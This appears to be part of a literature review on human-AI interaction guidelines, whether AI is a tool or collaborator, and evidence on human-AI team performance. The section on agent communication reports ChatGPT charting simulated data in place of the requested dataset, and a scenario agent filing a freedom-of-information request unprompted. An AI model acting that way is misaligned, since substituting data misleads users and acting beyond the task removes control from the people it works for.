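### From 168 candidates to 18

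The team collected 168 candidate guidelines from companies' advice, press articles and research papers. Three members grouped them into 35 concepts, then cut these to 20 by removing any that seemed too vague, too specific to one kind of product, or not particular to AI. Eleven members spent an hour looking for examples of the 20 in products of their choice, 13 in all. They merged some guidelines, dropped others and split a few, partly to make each a short instruction without an "and" in it, and ended up with 18.

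For the main study, the team recruited 49 practitioners, mostly researchers and designers, through mailing lists at a large software company. Each took one AI feature of a familiar product, such as route planning in a navigation app, and looked for cases where it followed or violated each guideline. The 20 products came from ten categories, including email, online shopping and voice assistants. After removing duplicates and misunderstandings, the team had 785 examples: 313 applications, 277 violations, 89 neutral cases and 106 judgements that a guideline did not apply. These popular products broke the guidelines almost as often as they followed them. The team identified three guidelines related to judgement, G2, G11 and G17, as relevant but not widely implemented.

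Participants had confused guidelines with each other 56 times, so the team reworded nine guidelines and asked 11 experts from the same company to compare the old and new versions. The experts preferred the new wording for all but G15. Five of them still found it hard to distinguish G1 from G2. The distinction matters because a researcher can easily mistake a tool that can summarise trials for one that does so reliably.

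This is decent evidence that the guidelines are relevant to many products and that designers can mostly understand them. The team didn't measure any decisions, so the work doesn't show that users make better ones when a product follows the guidelines. Most of the features were also low-stakes, such as recommending songs or sorting photos, and Amershi and colleagues accept that high-risk areas may need their own guidelines.

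In *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared Microsoft's list with Google's 113 guidelines and Apple's 59, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its guidelines. They called for research on how far the companies follow their own advice. Microsoft's web page for product teams, *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, now offers a library of examples and a workbook for choosing which guidelines to prioritise.

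### What the team left out

Two of the merged guidelines, "informing the user when to take control" and "fallback to a human where appropriate", matter a great deal for keeping judgement with people. The evaluators found few examples of either in their 13 products and decided that both were instances of G10. But the final wording of G10 mentions neither a human nor taking control, so a designer who reads only the published list will not find either idea. The method made this loss likely, because evaluators who keep what they can find in existing products will tend to discard whatever those products lack, including things that users need.

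The team had already dropped "build trust" as too vague to design for directly, and Microsoft explains that it replaced such broad aims with specific actions visible in the interface. This seems right, given Shneiderman's distinction between trusted and trustworthy systems. But by focusing on visible actions, the team also excluded Horvitz's principle of weighing costs, benefits and uncertainties before acting, since that weighing happens in the underlying model.

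Amershi and colleagues say that their guidelines "only begin to touch" on fairness and wider ethical questions. They add that a system could follow both G5 and G6 and still have serious effects on people's lives or livelihoods.

All 18 guidelines concern how a system should behave, and none covers what its user must do or who is accountable for the result. A researcher could use a tool that follows every one of them and publish the hypothesis without reading any papers. The omission is reasonable in a list about interfaces, and the other companies' guidelines share it. Wright and colleagues sorted 194 guidelines from the three companies into twelve categories, such as privacy, errors and explainability, and none of the categories is about who is accountable for a system's output.

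It does limit what the list can support. Chan and others who describe AI as a collaborator can cite the list for ways to keep a person in control of a system, but they need another source for the claim that the person remains responsible.

A few of the guidelines would at least help someone who later has to account for their work. If a reader writes a year after publication to ask about one of the forty papers, the researcher may want to know whether the tool has changed since, and a tool that followed G18 would have notified them. But G12 covers only short-term memory, and no guideline requires a lasting record of what the tool produced and what the researcher changed.

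### Do users benefit when a product follows them?

In *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*, Li, Vorvoreanu, Amershi and colleagues (2023) ran 18 online experiments, one for each guideline, to test how it affects the people who use a product. Each participant read short descriptions of two fictional office products that differed only in whether they followed the guideline, then rated both and chose one. Some participants read that the products worked well most of the time, and others read that they worked well only sometimes.

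Sixteen of the experiments worked. Of the 1,043 people whose answers the team analysed, 87 per cent preferred the product that followed the guideline. The product was preferred by 56 of 60 people for correction (G9), 62 of 66 for scoping when in doubt (G10) and 64 of 65 for explanation (G11). Being able to change the system's suggestions had a large effect on whether people felt in control, accounting for an estimated 32 per cent of the variation in their answers.

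Showing relevant information (G4) divided people much more, 40 to 26. The product that followed this guideline showed only the acronym definition that fitted the user's workplace and document. Eleven people found this too limiting, and one wanted to see every definition rather than let the software narrow the options. A researcher could reasonably make the same complaint about a summary that includes only the outcomes the tool ranked as relevant.

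The experiments on G2 and G16 failed because the two products did not differ in the way the team had intended. For G2, one product offered "designs you might like" and the other "designs you will like". Of 60 people, 22 could not tell the descriptions apart, and another 20 noticed the wording but did not take it as a sign of how well the product worked. Li and colleagues discarded the data. However, the first phrase closely resembles the music service's "we think you'll like", which a practitioner had rated in the 2019 study as a clear application of G2. If 42 people out of 60 learn nothing about reliability from such a phrase, a product can satisfy an expert evaluator on G2 without informing most of its users.

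The result for explanation is more worrying. People trusted a spreadsheet product more when it offered an explanation of the charts it recommended. The increase was larger when the product performed worse, though the difference was tiny. Anderson, Li and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* and point out that participants saw only a button for the explanation, never the explanation itself. A little extra trust may be sensible, since a product that provides explanations is easier to check, but these participants had not checked anything. Li and colleagues call the effect concerning and connect it with experiments on over-reliance.

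Anderson and colleagues also compared people who are cautious about technology with people who are more willing to take risks. The button made both groups feel more in control, but almost everyone who still did not feel in control was cautious. Anderson and colleagues suggest that cautious people may have needed to see what the explanation contained.

None of these participants used a product or had an error to catch. Li and colleagues cite evidence that attitudes in surveys of this kind predict behaviour, but preferring an editable summary is very different from noticing that its entry for one paper is wrong. The participants were also more favourable to AI than the American public. The experiments show fairly convincingly that people want products that follow most of the guidelines, but not whether following them improves anyone's judgement.

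### Extending the guidelines to agents

The 2019 guidelines suit features that make one suggestion at a time, but an agent may take dozens of steps before its user sees anything. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (2024), Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, including Amershi and Horvitz, argue that designers therefore need to revisit the earlier guidance. They start from the idea of common ground, which here means that the user and the agent are working from compatible information about the goal, the plan and the state of the work.

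They list twelve challenges:

- The agent has to convey what it can do, what it is about to do, what it is doing now, what side effects it has caused and whether it has achieved the goal.
- The user has to convey the goal, any preferences about how to reach it, and what the agent should do differently next time.
- Throughout, designers have to help users verify the agent's behaviour, keep that behaviour consistent, choose a suitable level of detail and decide which past interactions the agent should take into account.

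Even making clear what the system can do becomes difficult. When Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT to chart a dataset of leaf measurements, it charted simulated data instead. The system could sometimes browse the web, but the command line where it ran its code had no internet access. Telling the user that it could browse the web would have been accurate but misleading.

G16 covers the consequences of the user's actions for the system, but an agent's own actions can have consequences for the outside world. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent that cannot get the data it needs from a website starts to file a freedom-of-information request on the user's behalf.

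The challenge most relevant to the forty papers is telling whether the agent has achieved its goal. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that compiles a literature review. The user must check that the review represents each source accurately, cites it correctly and includes the important work. Omissions are especially hard to check. If a long report contains nothing by a particular author, the user cannot tell from the report whether the agent searched everywhere that author might have published. When the team asked ChatGPT for recent papers citing an earlier one, it returned two, although a few hundred papers had cited it. Microsoft's Copilot returned links to the earlier paper itself.

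Bansal and colleagues suggest linking each claim to its source and giving an overview of the agent's steps that users can open for more detail. They also recognise that an agent can give users too much information. In another scenario, an agent that manages social media sends its user so many updates that the user misses the important one, about a post rescheduled to coincide with a sensitive event. They do not test any of these remedies. They end by calling for new guidelines rather than offering a set, and they place ethical questions outside the paper's scope.

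*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, from a group at Carnegie Mellon University, offers 14 principles that draw on 106 papers published since 2019 and keep the same four stages. Three evaluators used them to rate nine agents on a scale from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged 1.14, while Consensus, a search engine for research papers, averaged −0.31. The agents did worst on preventing unhealthy dependency, at −1.22. Ratings from three people are weak evidence for ranking products, but the low score on dependency is consistent with the 2019 list, which has no guideline on it. *ADEPTS* (2025) is a smaller framework of the same kind, with six principles and tiers of capability meant to guide future benchmarks.

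One of the 14 principles looks doubtful for research. It puts consistent behaviour ahead of accuracy because people can adapt to systematic errors but not to random ones. The main evidence comes from people working with an agent in real time, where they can see the errors and compensate. A researcher who does not know about a systematic error cannot adapt to it. If a tool always mistakes attendance for achievement, the error will bias the conclusion from all forty papers in one direction, whereas random errors might partly cancel out.

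Another principle, shared repair, is more relevant to responsibility. It divides the work of recovering from a misunderstanding between the agent and the user, mainly because users in one study of conversational agents preferred this to doing all the adapting themselves. But it covers only who helps to fix a mistake, not who must explain it to a journal.

*Human Tool* (2026) adapts the stages of the 2019 guidelines to work led by an AI system rather than a person. The system divides up the task and asks people for preferences, constraints, judgements or creative ideas. It is meant to obtain specific input without handing evaluation of the whole back to the person. In the case of the forty papers, it might ask the researcher whether attendance counts as achievement, then continue with the answer. The researcher could answer many such questions well without ever considering whether the hypothesis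 deserves a year's work.

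## Is an AI system a collaborator or a tool?

An AI system that divides up the work and sends questions to the researcher no longer seems obviously a "tool". Chan prefers "collaborator", citing Shneiderman's 2020 paper and the 2019 guidelines of Amershi and colleagues, but neither work supports the word. In a draft of the paper dated February 2020, Shneiderman wrote that computers "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners". Amershi and colleagues wrote about "AI-infused systems", meaning products with AI features that people use directly, and took no side on whether these are collaborators or tools.

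Like Chan, Xu cites the same 2020 paper among the sources for a statement that AI systems can interact with people "collaboratively rather than merely as tools", although Xu also counts Shneiderman among the critics of human-AI teaming. The mistake is easy to make because Chan and Shneiderman agree about almost everything except whether to call AI a collaborator or a tool. Chan's "cognitive collaborators" make no decisions and only help with tasks inside a role, such as designer or evaluator, while the researcher holds the role and is accountable for it. Shneiderman could describe all of that as a good tool, so the citation supports Chan's claim about responsibility but not the claim about collaboration.

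### Shneiderman's four alternatives

Shneiderman's objection is partly about design. He thinks people collaborate with managers, peers and subordinates, and that designers who think of the computer as another colleague overlook the sophisticated algorithms, advanced sensors, information-dense displays and powerful machinery that computers have and people lack. He also expects designers to support people better once it is clear that people are responsible.

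Tong quotes his plea for designers to stop portraying "intelligent autonomous teammates" and describe "powerful tool-like appliances and tele-operated devices" instead. Each of the four models in his 2022 book replaces a popular image of AI, and the right-hand column below shows how that model applies to the forty papers.

| Popular image | Shneiderman's replacement | Example | For the forty papers |
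|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent agent | Supertool, which extends a person's abilities | Phone camera | A search with filters for outcome and sample size |
| Teammate | Tele-bot, which a person steers | Surgical robot | A program that extracts the figures the researcher points to |
| Autonomous system | Control centre, where people monitor many machines | Hospital centre for pain-relief devices | A screen that shows which papers the system has read |
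| Humanlike robot | Active appliance, which runs by itself once set | Dishwasher | A weekly search that saves new trials to a folder |

All four would be useful to the researcher, but none obviously covers the other half of the request, a hypothesis worth testing. A supertool could generate twenty candidates for the researcher to sort, but suggesting an idea that nobody specified is closer to what a colleague does than to what a camera does. The 2020 paper also contains no comparison of products designed under the two metaphors, so the claim that "teammate" leads to worse designs is plausible but untested there.

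### Collaboration between unequal parties

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to the concept of human-AI collaboration. They argue that collaboration assumes the parties are of similar status, or at least behave as if they were, with both capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. They think current AI systems don't meet this condition, because at least one human always chooses a machine's ends, even when the machine has a lot of freedom in choosing its means. They call this relationship heteronomy, the opposite of autonomy.

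"Similar status" has to mean something like both being able to answer for what they do, since people of different rank, such as a professor and a first-year student, can collaborate. Read this way, the premise is reasonable and fits Bovens's account of accountability, since no forum can impose consequences on a summarising tool. The phrase about behaving as if they were of similar status is harder to defend, because a system that proposes ideas, raises objections and revises its work already behaves somewhat like a peer. Evans and colleagues therefore need a further reason not to call it a collaborator. They appeal to human dignity and transparency, which they think may require a sharp line between real and "faux" peers.

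Their point about ends seems more useful in practice. The person who chose the machine's ends may not be its user, and the two may want different things. At work, the "co-worker" will usually belong to the employer. Suppose a publisher runs the tool that summarises the forty papers and has set it to favour its own journals. The researcher ought to ask whose purposes the tool serves, but thinking of it as a collaborator makes this less likely. Thinking of it as a tool doesn't prompt the question either, because people generally assume that a tool serves whoever is using it.

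Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, argues that calling an AI system a collaborator gives it credit for other people's labour. Ordinary software involves a programmer and a user, and each gets credit for their own part. AI systems also depend on data labellers, who supply the examples from which a system learns, including the Kenyan workers who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling material for ChatGPT's toxicity filters. Sarkar considers "tool" or "instrument" more accurate and fairer. The complaint is a good one, but the remedy looks weak, since few people who buy a tool ask whose labour went into making it.

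In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) also reject the view of large models as intelligent agents as "fundamentally misconceived". They treat the models, like writing and print, as a way for people to use what other people know. On that view, any collaboration is between the researcher and the people who wrote the forty papers.

### Systems that plan, ask and adapt

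The term "co-active partners" in Shneiderman's sentence comes from coactive design, a method that Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014 for people who work with robots. Designers start from interdependence by asking, for each step of a job, who can do it, who could help, and what the parties would need from each other for that help to work. They turn the answers into requirements for observability (each party can see the relevant state of the other), predictability (each can anticipate what the other will do) and directability (each can influence what the other does).

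With the forty papers, the researcher would need to see which ones the system had skipped, know in advance how it handles attendance, and be able to make it reread a trial. The system, in turn, would need the researcher's criteria for a sound trial and a way to interrupt if the researcher overlooked one.

None of this requires the machine to have moral standing. Much of it overlaps with Shneiderman's own principles, such as continuous display and informative feedback, and he quotes a 2013 critique of the "myths of autonomy" that Johnson co-wrote. Their disagreement is therefore narrower than his sentence suggests. They disagree mainly about whether the person and the machine should influence each other, and his own interlocks already let a machine constrain a person.

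Research on human-AI teams borrows from research on human teams. Tong reports that human teams tend to perform better when their members share an understanding of the task, the equipment, each other's skills and who does what. Researchers are now trying to create a similar shared understanding between people and AI systems. For example, a researcher who uses an AI system to read papers should know that it often misreads those with several outcomes, and the system should have a record that the researcher wants to judge small trials personally.

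*Assessing Open-Ended Human-Computer Collaboration Systems* sets out eight properties of a successful machine partner. For example, either party should be able to take or cede the initiative, and the machine should be able to help resolve misunderstandings in conversation. Evaluators can check a system against these properties, and current agents would probably do fairly well. An agent that drafts a search plan, asks whether attendance counts as achievement and changes the plan after the answer is doing things that ordinary tools don't do. A researcher who thinks of it as an ordinary tool may not expect it to have made choices of its own.

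There is also an ethical argument for calling AI systems collaborators. According to *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, a person and an AI system can each act correctly and still produce a wrong result together, so ethicists should assess the collaboration as a whole. Suppose a system accurately reports that later start times improved "school outcomes", and a researcher reasonably takes this to mean marks. Neither step is clearly wrong, but the published claim is false. This is a good reason to study the two together, but a weaker reason to call them collaborators, because accident investigators study pilots and autopilots together without treating the autopilot as a colleague.

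People who disagree about whether an AI system is a collaborator are mostly applying different tests, and a system can easily pass one and fail the other. Those who accept the term look at how the system interacts, while those who reject it ask whether the system can be responsible.

### Partners under human leadership

Xu gives AI systems a dual role of "tool + collaborator", on the condition that people keep the leadership and the ultimate authority. If people review and decide everything that matters, calling the system a "collaborator" means little more than that it is active. But if agents outpace their reviewers, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, the partnership loses the human leadership that its safety depended on.

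"Co-pilot" is a more specific version of the same compromise. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion article in Communications of the ACM, favours the term because a co-pilot works under direction while the pilot makes the critical decisions and has ultimate responsibility. In the article, a co-pilot is expected to converse fluently, bring complementary skills, help monitor the situation and take over tasks when needed. The article supports this hierarchy partly because it makes clear who is accountable, while acknowledging that human oversight won't always give better outcomes and that machines may be more accurate at some predictions and diagnoses.

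The article's own account of the 1977 Tenerife disaster, the deadliest accident in aviation history, complicates the comparison with a co-pilot. One cited cause was the reluctance of junior crew to challenge their captain. A good co-pilot is subordinate but speaks up, which Tenerife showed to be vital. A summarising system that defers to a researcher's favourite hypothesis would be subordinate but fail to speak up. Human co-pilots also hold licences that they can lose, so the comparison does not extend to accountability.

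*Beyond the tool vs. teammate debate* proposes "sidekick", a term borrowed from popular fiction, for a system that both does work and helps someone else do it. Its authors have used the metaphor in intelligence analysis, aircraft maintenance and missile defence, and report that it gave them design ideas they would not otherwise have had. The word fits the mixed request about the forty papers, where the system condenses the literature itself and helps the researcher think of a hypothesis. It places responsibility roughly where "co-pilot" does, with the person being helped.

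### Guest's objection to "human-centred AI"

Guest (2025), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, challenges the term "human-centred AI". Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a machine or algorithm seems to take over some human cognitive labour, however little. Such a relationship always involves people, whether as users, programmers or data workers, so all AI is human-centred and the label does not distinguish one kind of AI from another.

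Guest would rather ask what the relationship does to people's abilities, and distinguishes three possibilities:

- Enhancement is beneficial. People who learn the abacus gain a skill and also get better at mental arithmetic.
- Replacement is neutral. An adult who can already add loses nothing important by using a calculator.
- Displacement is harmful, because people lose a skill or never acquire it. A child who uses a calculator before learning to add is an example.

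Guest classes image generators, companion chatbots and large language models that write essays as displacement, and does not think "tool" suits them either. Someone sawing wood puts in labour, often more than the saw's maker did, whereas a chatbot's user contributes only the prompt.

The label "human-centred AI" is meaningful even if every AI system involves people. All medicine involves patients, but "patient-centred care" still distinguishes hospitals that organise themselves around patients from those that don't. Likewise, advocates of human-centred AI are making a claim about whose abilities and interests should guide design, and a system can fail to meet that standard however many people it involves.

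Guest's three categories are more useful, though the verdict on language models fits them badly. If a calculator can be harmless for an adult and harmful for a child, the same should be possible for a summary of forty papers. A doctoral student who has never read a trial closely may not learn how if they rely on the summary. An experienced reviewer who uses it to decide which papers to open first probably loses much less. Guest does identify one real difference, since anyone can specify and verify what a calculator should return. The reviewer has no such guarantee about the summary, so has to keep reading trials closely to check it.

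### Does the name change what people do?

Whether people call an AI system a collaborator or a tool might affect how they divide the work, what they expect and whom they blame. A researcher who thinks of the system as a colleague may hand over a whole review and assume that it will mention any doubts. If they thought of it as a tool, they might hand over less and feel more responsible for checking the result.

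The most informative experiment so far is in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a preliminary paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026). Of the 1,261 human resources and finance managers surveyed, 31 per cent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisations list AI agents on charts of their staff or workflow. A week or so later, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but one group read that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents, another that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and a third that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee.

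Across the 813 managers in the analysis, the label had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. It did have an effect among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their charts:

| Outcome in organisations with AI agents on their charts | "AI tool" | "AI employee" (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors, from 0 to 1 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review when a needless request was costly | 50% | 72% |
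| Share of accountability managers gave themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Share they gave the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues think the label matters only where people find it credible. One manager they interviewed said of an AI system's mistakes that "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

This evidence is only suggestive. If 23 per cent of those who finished came from such organisations, the subgroup had only about 60 managers for each label. Organisations were not randomly assigned to list AI agents, although the team found that company size, industry and the managers' own use of AI did not explain the pattern. The descriptions also differed in more than the name. In the tool group's description, managers had produced the drafts themselves with a tool they had recently started using, while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People may check their own draft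 differently from a subordinate's, whatever they call the software. Wiles more or less accepts this as the mechanism, telling HRD in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers start to think "I'm delegating to an employee".

Popular accounts have made the finding sound more general than it is. The Boston Consulting Group, where several of the researchers work, says in its summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) that managers found 18 per cent fewer errors, in a study of "more than 1,200 managers". The summary omits both the subgroup and the overall null result. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, reports both, but adds that managers were most careful with work from a human. In the full sample, managers were almost equally accurate with the human's drafts and the tool's.

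Other experiments give mixed results. *Data for "The Teammate Trap"* (Nosratabadi, 2026) describes two studies of 400 people each, one on screening investments and one on moderating content. They tested whether people put in less effort when the AI system is described as a "teammate" rather than an "analytical tool", and whether holding them accountable helps. According to the title, the teammate framing does induce loafing, but the description of the data gives no effect sizes. In an online experiment in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, people did not necessarily see the AI system in the role the researchers had given it, but those who saw it as a teammate felt more team cohesion. A label may therefore have little effect unless people believe it, which would also explain the null result among most of the managers.

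In one of the four studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), 602 people considered wrongdoing or mistakes in processing bank loans. In the high-harm version, they gave a human worker about 14 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when the worker's partner was an AI system than when it was another human. The study compared two kinds of partner, not two names for the same system, so people could hold themselves more responsible beside an AI system than beside a human and still feel less responsible once their employer gives the system a job title.

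Advice to managers is split over whether to treat AI agents like employees. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating them more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability. Matthew Kropp, a co-author of the org-chart experiment, told Fortune (2026) that "there can't actually be accountability for an AI", because nobody can hire, fire or review it, and that a person has to be responsible. Yet Fuller also keeps humans responsible for oversight and risk. Wiles and colleagues suggest making a person ultimately responsible for each agent's work and setting standards that stop managers from passing a document to another reviewer instead of checking it themselves. A laboratory could follow both sets of advice by defining the literature agent's duties in detail and naming a researcher responsible for them.

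## Does a person working with AI do better than either alone?

If a laboratory names one researcher as responsible for its literature agent, everyone will know whom to ask about a mistake, but not whether the researcher's involvement makes mistakes rarer. Advocates of augmentation generally expect that it will, but "augment" can mean either of two comparisons. A person and an AI system working together may do better than the person would alone, which is augmentation. They may also do better than either would alone, which researchers call synergy.

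A person working with AI often does better than the person alone but no better than the AI alone, a result called augmentation without synergy. Whether this matters depends on whether the AI could be used alone. Where the law requires a person to decide, it can't be, so it is enough to know whether the AI helps. Where the AI could do the job alone and would do it better than the pair, adding the person makes the results worse.

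### A hundred cases

Suppose that on 100 cases the AI alone gets 90 right and the person alone gets 80. When they work together, the AI proposes an answer and the person makes the final choice. The person corrects 4 of the AI's 10 errors but overturns 7 of its correct answers, so the pair gets 90 + 4 − 7 = 87 right. That is seven more than the person alone and three fewer than the AI alone. A study that compared the pair only with the person would show a clear improvement but miss that the AI did better alone.

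The pair beats the AI only if the person corrects more errors than they overturn correct answers. This gets harder as the AI improves, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and o the share of its correct answers that the person overturns. Then:

- Accuracy of the pair = a × (1 − o) + (1 − a) × c
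- The pair beats the AI when c / o is greater than a / (1 − a)

If an AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the pair will do better than the AI alone only if the person is more than nine times as likely to correct an error as to overturn a correct answer. The person in the example is only about five times as likely. The ratio must exceed about 2.3 if the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and 99 if it is right 99 per cent of the time. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) develops a probabilistic condition of this kind. It uses seven clinical datasets and reports a "dominance trap" where the AI performs very well.

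The most a person and an AI could gain by working together depends on whether they get the same cases wrong. If the person makes 20 errors in 100 cases, the AI makes 10, and these errors are independent, both are wrong on only about two cases. Someone who always knew which answer to trust would then get about 98 right. If the person also fails on all ten cases that the AI gets wrong, even perfect choices would get only 90 right. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes that when this kind of overlap is high and people neglect it, giving them AI assistance is never the best arrangement, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

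### Two meta-analyses

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 26 October 2026), a meta-analysis, is the largest collection of evidence. It pools 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). For the 171 effect sizes where experimenters had also measured the AI alone, the person and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

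Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, with a small correction for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers pool results as different as diagnostic accuracy and the time taken to finish a task. On a test with a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.53 would mean a gain of about 11 points, and a g of −0.35 would mean a loss of 7. If the scores also followed a bell curve, a g of 0.53 would mean that the average person with AI outscored about 70 per cent of people working alone.

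The augmentation average comes from 451 experiments and the synergy average from 54, and experimenters who measure the AI alone may choose unusual tasks. The loss is probably slightly exaggerated, because the better partner is chosen after the results are known and may have scored well partly by luck. Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant. The gain over people alone may also be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger gains.

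AI agents did most of the work on this meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. One agent followed citations to and from each paper that qualified, which brought the total to 15,495. Another agent kept 2,403 after screening titles and abstracts, and a third read those it could obtain and kept 420. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and written in English, and it had to report an experiment that measured people's performance both alone and with a generative AI system. A further agent recorded the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes, and coded features such as the type of task and how the person and the AI worked together.

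This is much like handing over the forty papers, on a far larger scale. The three researchers "take full responsibility" for the conclusions. As what they call a sanity check, they checked 30 papers themselves at each stage. They also had an agent from a different model family re-examine random samples of 30. It agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. That is reassuring, but finding no errors in 30 papers is still compatible with errors in nearly one paper in ten.

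Results varied widely between experiments. An estimated 92.9 per cent of the variation for augmentation, and 93.8 per cent for synergy, reflected real differences rather than sampling chance (the I² statistic). The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular arrangement, and they hide cases in which AI made people perform worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which consultants using AI completed more tasks when the tasks were within its abilities, but scored 19 percentage points lower on correctness in a task just outside them.

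Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features of the experiments that might explain the variation. Working with AI improved people's performance more when the AI was the stronger partner, when it explained its answers, and when the two divided the work, for instance by taking different sub-tasks. Crowdworkers gained less than other participants. Pairs that divided the work also compared better with the stronger partner working alone (p = 0.031). But Vaccaro and colleagues ran many tests without correcting for their number, so chance alone would produce some results like this. They treat the findings as ideas for new experiments.

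Two years earlier, the same team found similar averages in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI. The two analyses have almost no studies in common.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, of which 171 include the AI alone |
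| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pair against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect of explanations | None detected | Larger gain over the person alone |
| Effect of dividing the work | None detected | Better results in both comparisons |

The most useful finding from 2024 is that the pair's performance depended on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = +0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). This is consistent with people improving more when they work with a stronger AI, because a person who is weak at a task can improve a great deal with its help and still do worse than the AI alone.

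Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment that kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. To explain the difference, they offer the plausible hypothesis that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong.

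Pairs of people and AI did better at creating content than at making decisions, as in the evidence that Tong summarised. For creation tasks, the average effect size was +0.19 compared with the better partner working alone. This is weak evidence of a benefit from collaboration, because the average came from only 34 effect sizes and was not statistically different from zero.

### Trials with doctors

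Medical diagnosis is a convenient test because written cases have known answers and researchers can score the AI on the same cases as the doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, worked through difficult cases with open-ended answers. The researchers randomly assigned 53 participants to see suggestions from GPT-5 after giving a first answer, while the other 44 worked without AI. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the participant's top three.

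Doctors without AI were right in 37.2 per cent of cases and those with it in 57.5 per cent, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent. Bad suggestions rarely misled the doctors. Of 69 answers that were correct at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The doctors did worse than GPT-5 mainly because they kept their own wrong answers. In 178 cases they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, but they corrected only 85 and overruled GPT-5 in the other 93.

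Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, report enough detail to do the whole sum. They had 46 physicians each answer 16 multiple-choice questions in dermatology, first alone and then after seeing an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The reported counts imply the following for the 736 decisions:

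| | Decisions | Per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| CORA's answer was right | 644 | 87.5 |
| CORA was wrong but the physician ended up right | + 31 | + 4.2 |
| CORA was right but the physician ended up wrong | − 67 | − 9.1 |
| Physician with CORA was right | 608 | 82.6 |

These physicians were about three times as likely to correct one of CORA's errors as to reject one of its correct answers. Given CORA's accuracy, that ratio had to be more than seven for them to do better than CORA alone. In 61 of the 67 cases where CORA was right and the physician's final answer was wrong, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt CORA's. The trial had no control group, so some of the physicians' improvement over working alone may have come from thinking about each question twice.

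Other trials test only whether people do better with AI than without it. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 physicians to search the internet with or without help from a specialised AI model. Among the 76 who finished, those with the model diagnosed 49.4 per cent of the rare diseases correctly, compared with 28.0 per cent for those without it. The gain is large, but this comparison cannot show whether the physicians improved on the model's own answers.

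In at least one trial, novices working with AI did better than either novices or AI alone. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students solved three cases each. Those who could use ChatGPT-4o put the right diagnosis first in 77.5 per cent of cases, against 32.4 per cent for the others, and also did better than the model alone. Three cases are too few to settle much, but the result suggests that a weaker human partner does not always make the pair perform worse than the AI would alone.

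### Designing a better pair

Defenders of collaboration can reply that these averages mix good arrangements with bad ones. The best support comes from two trials that used the same diagnostic cases and scoring. In the earlier trial, by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had either ordinary resources alone or ordinary resources plus GPT-4. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

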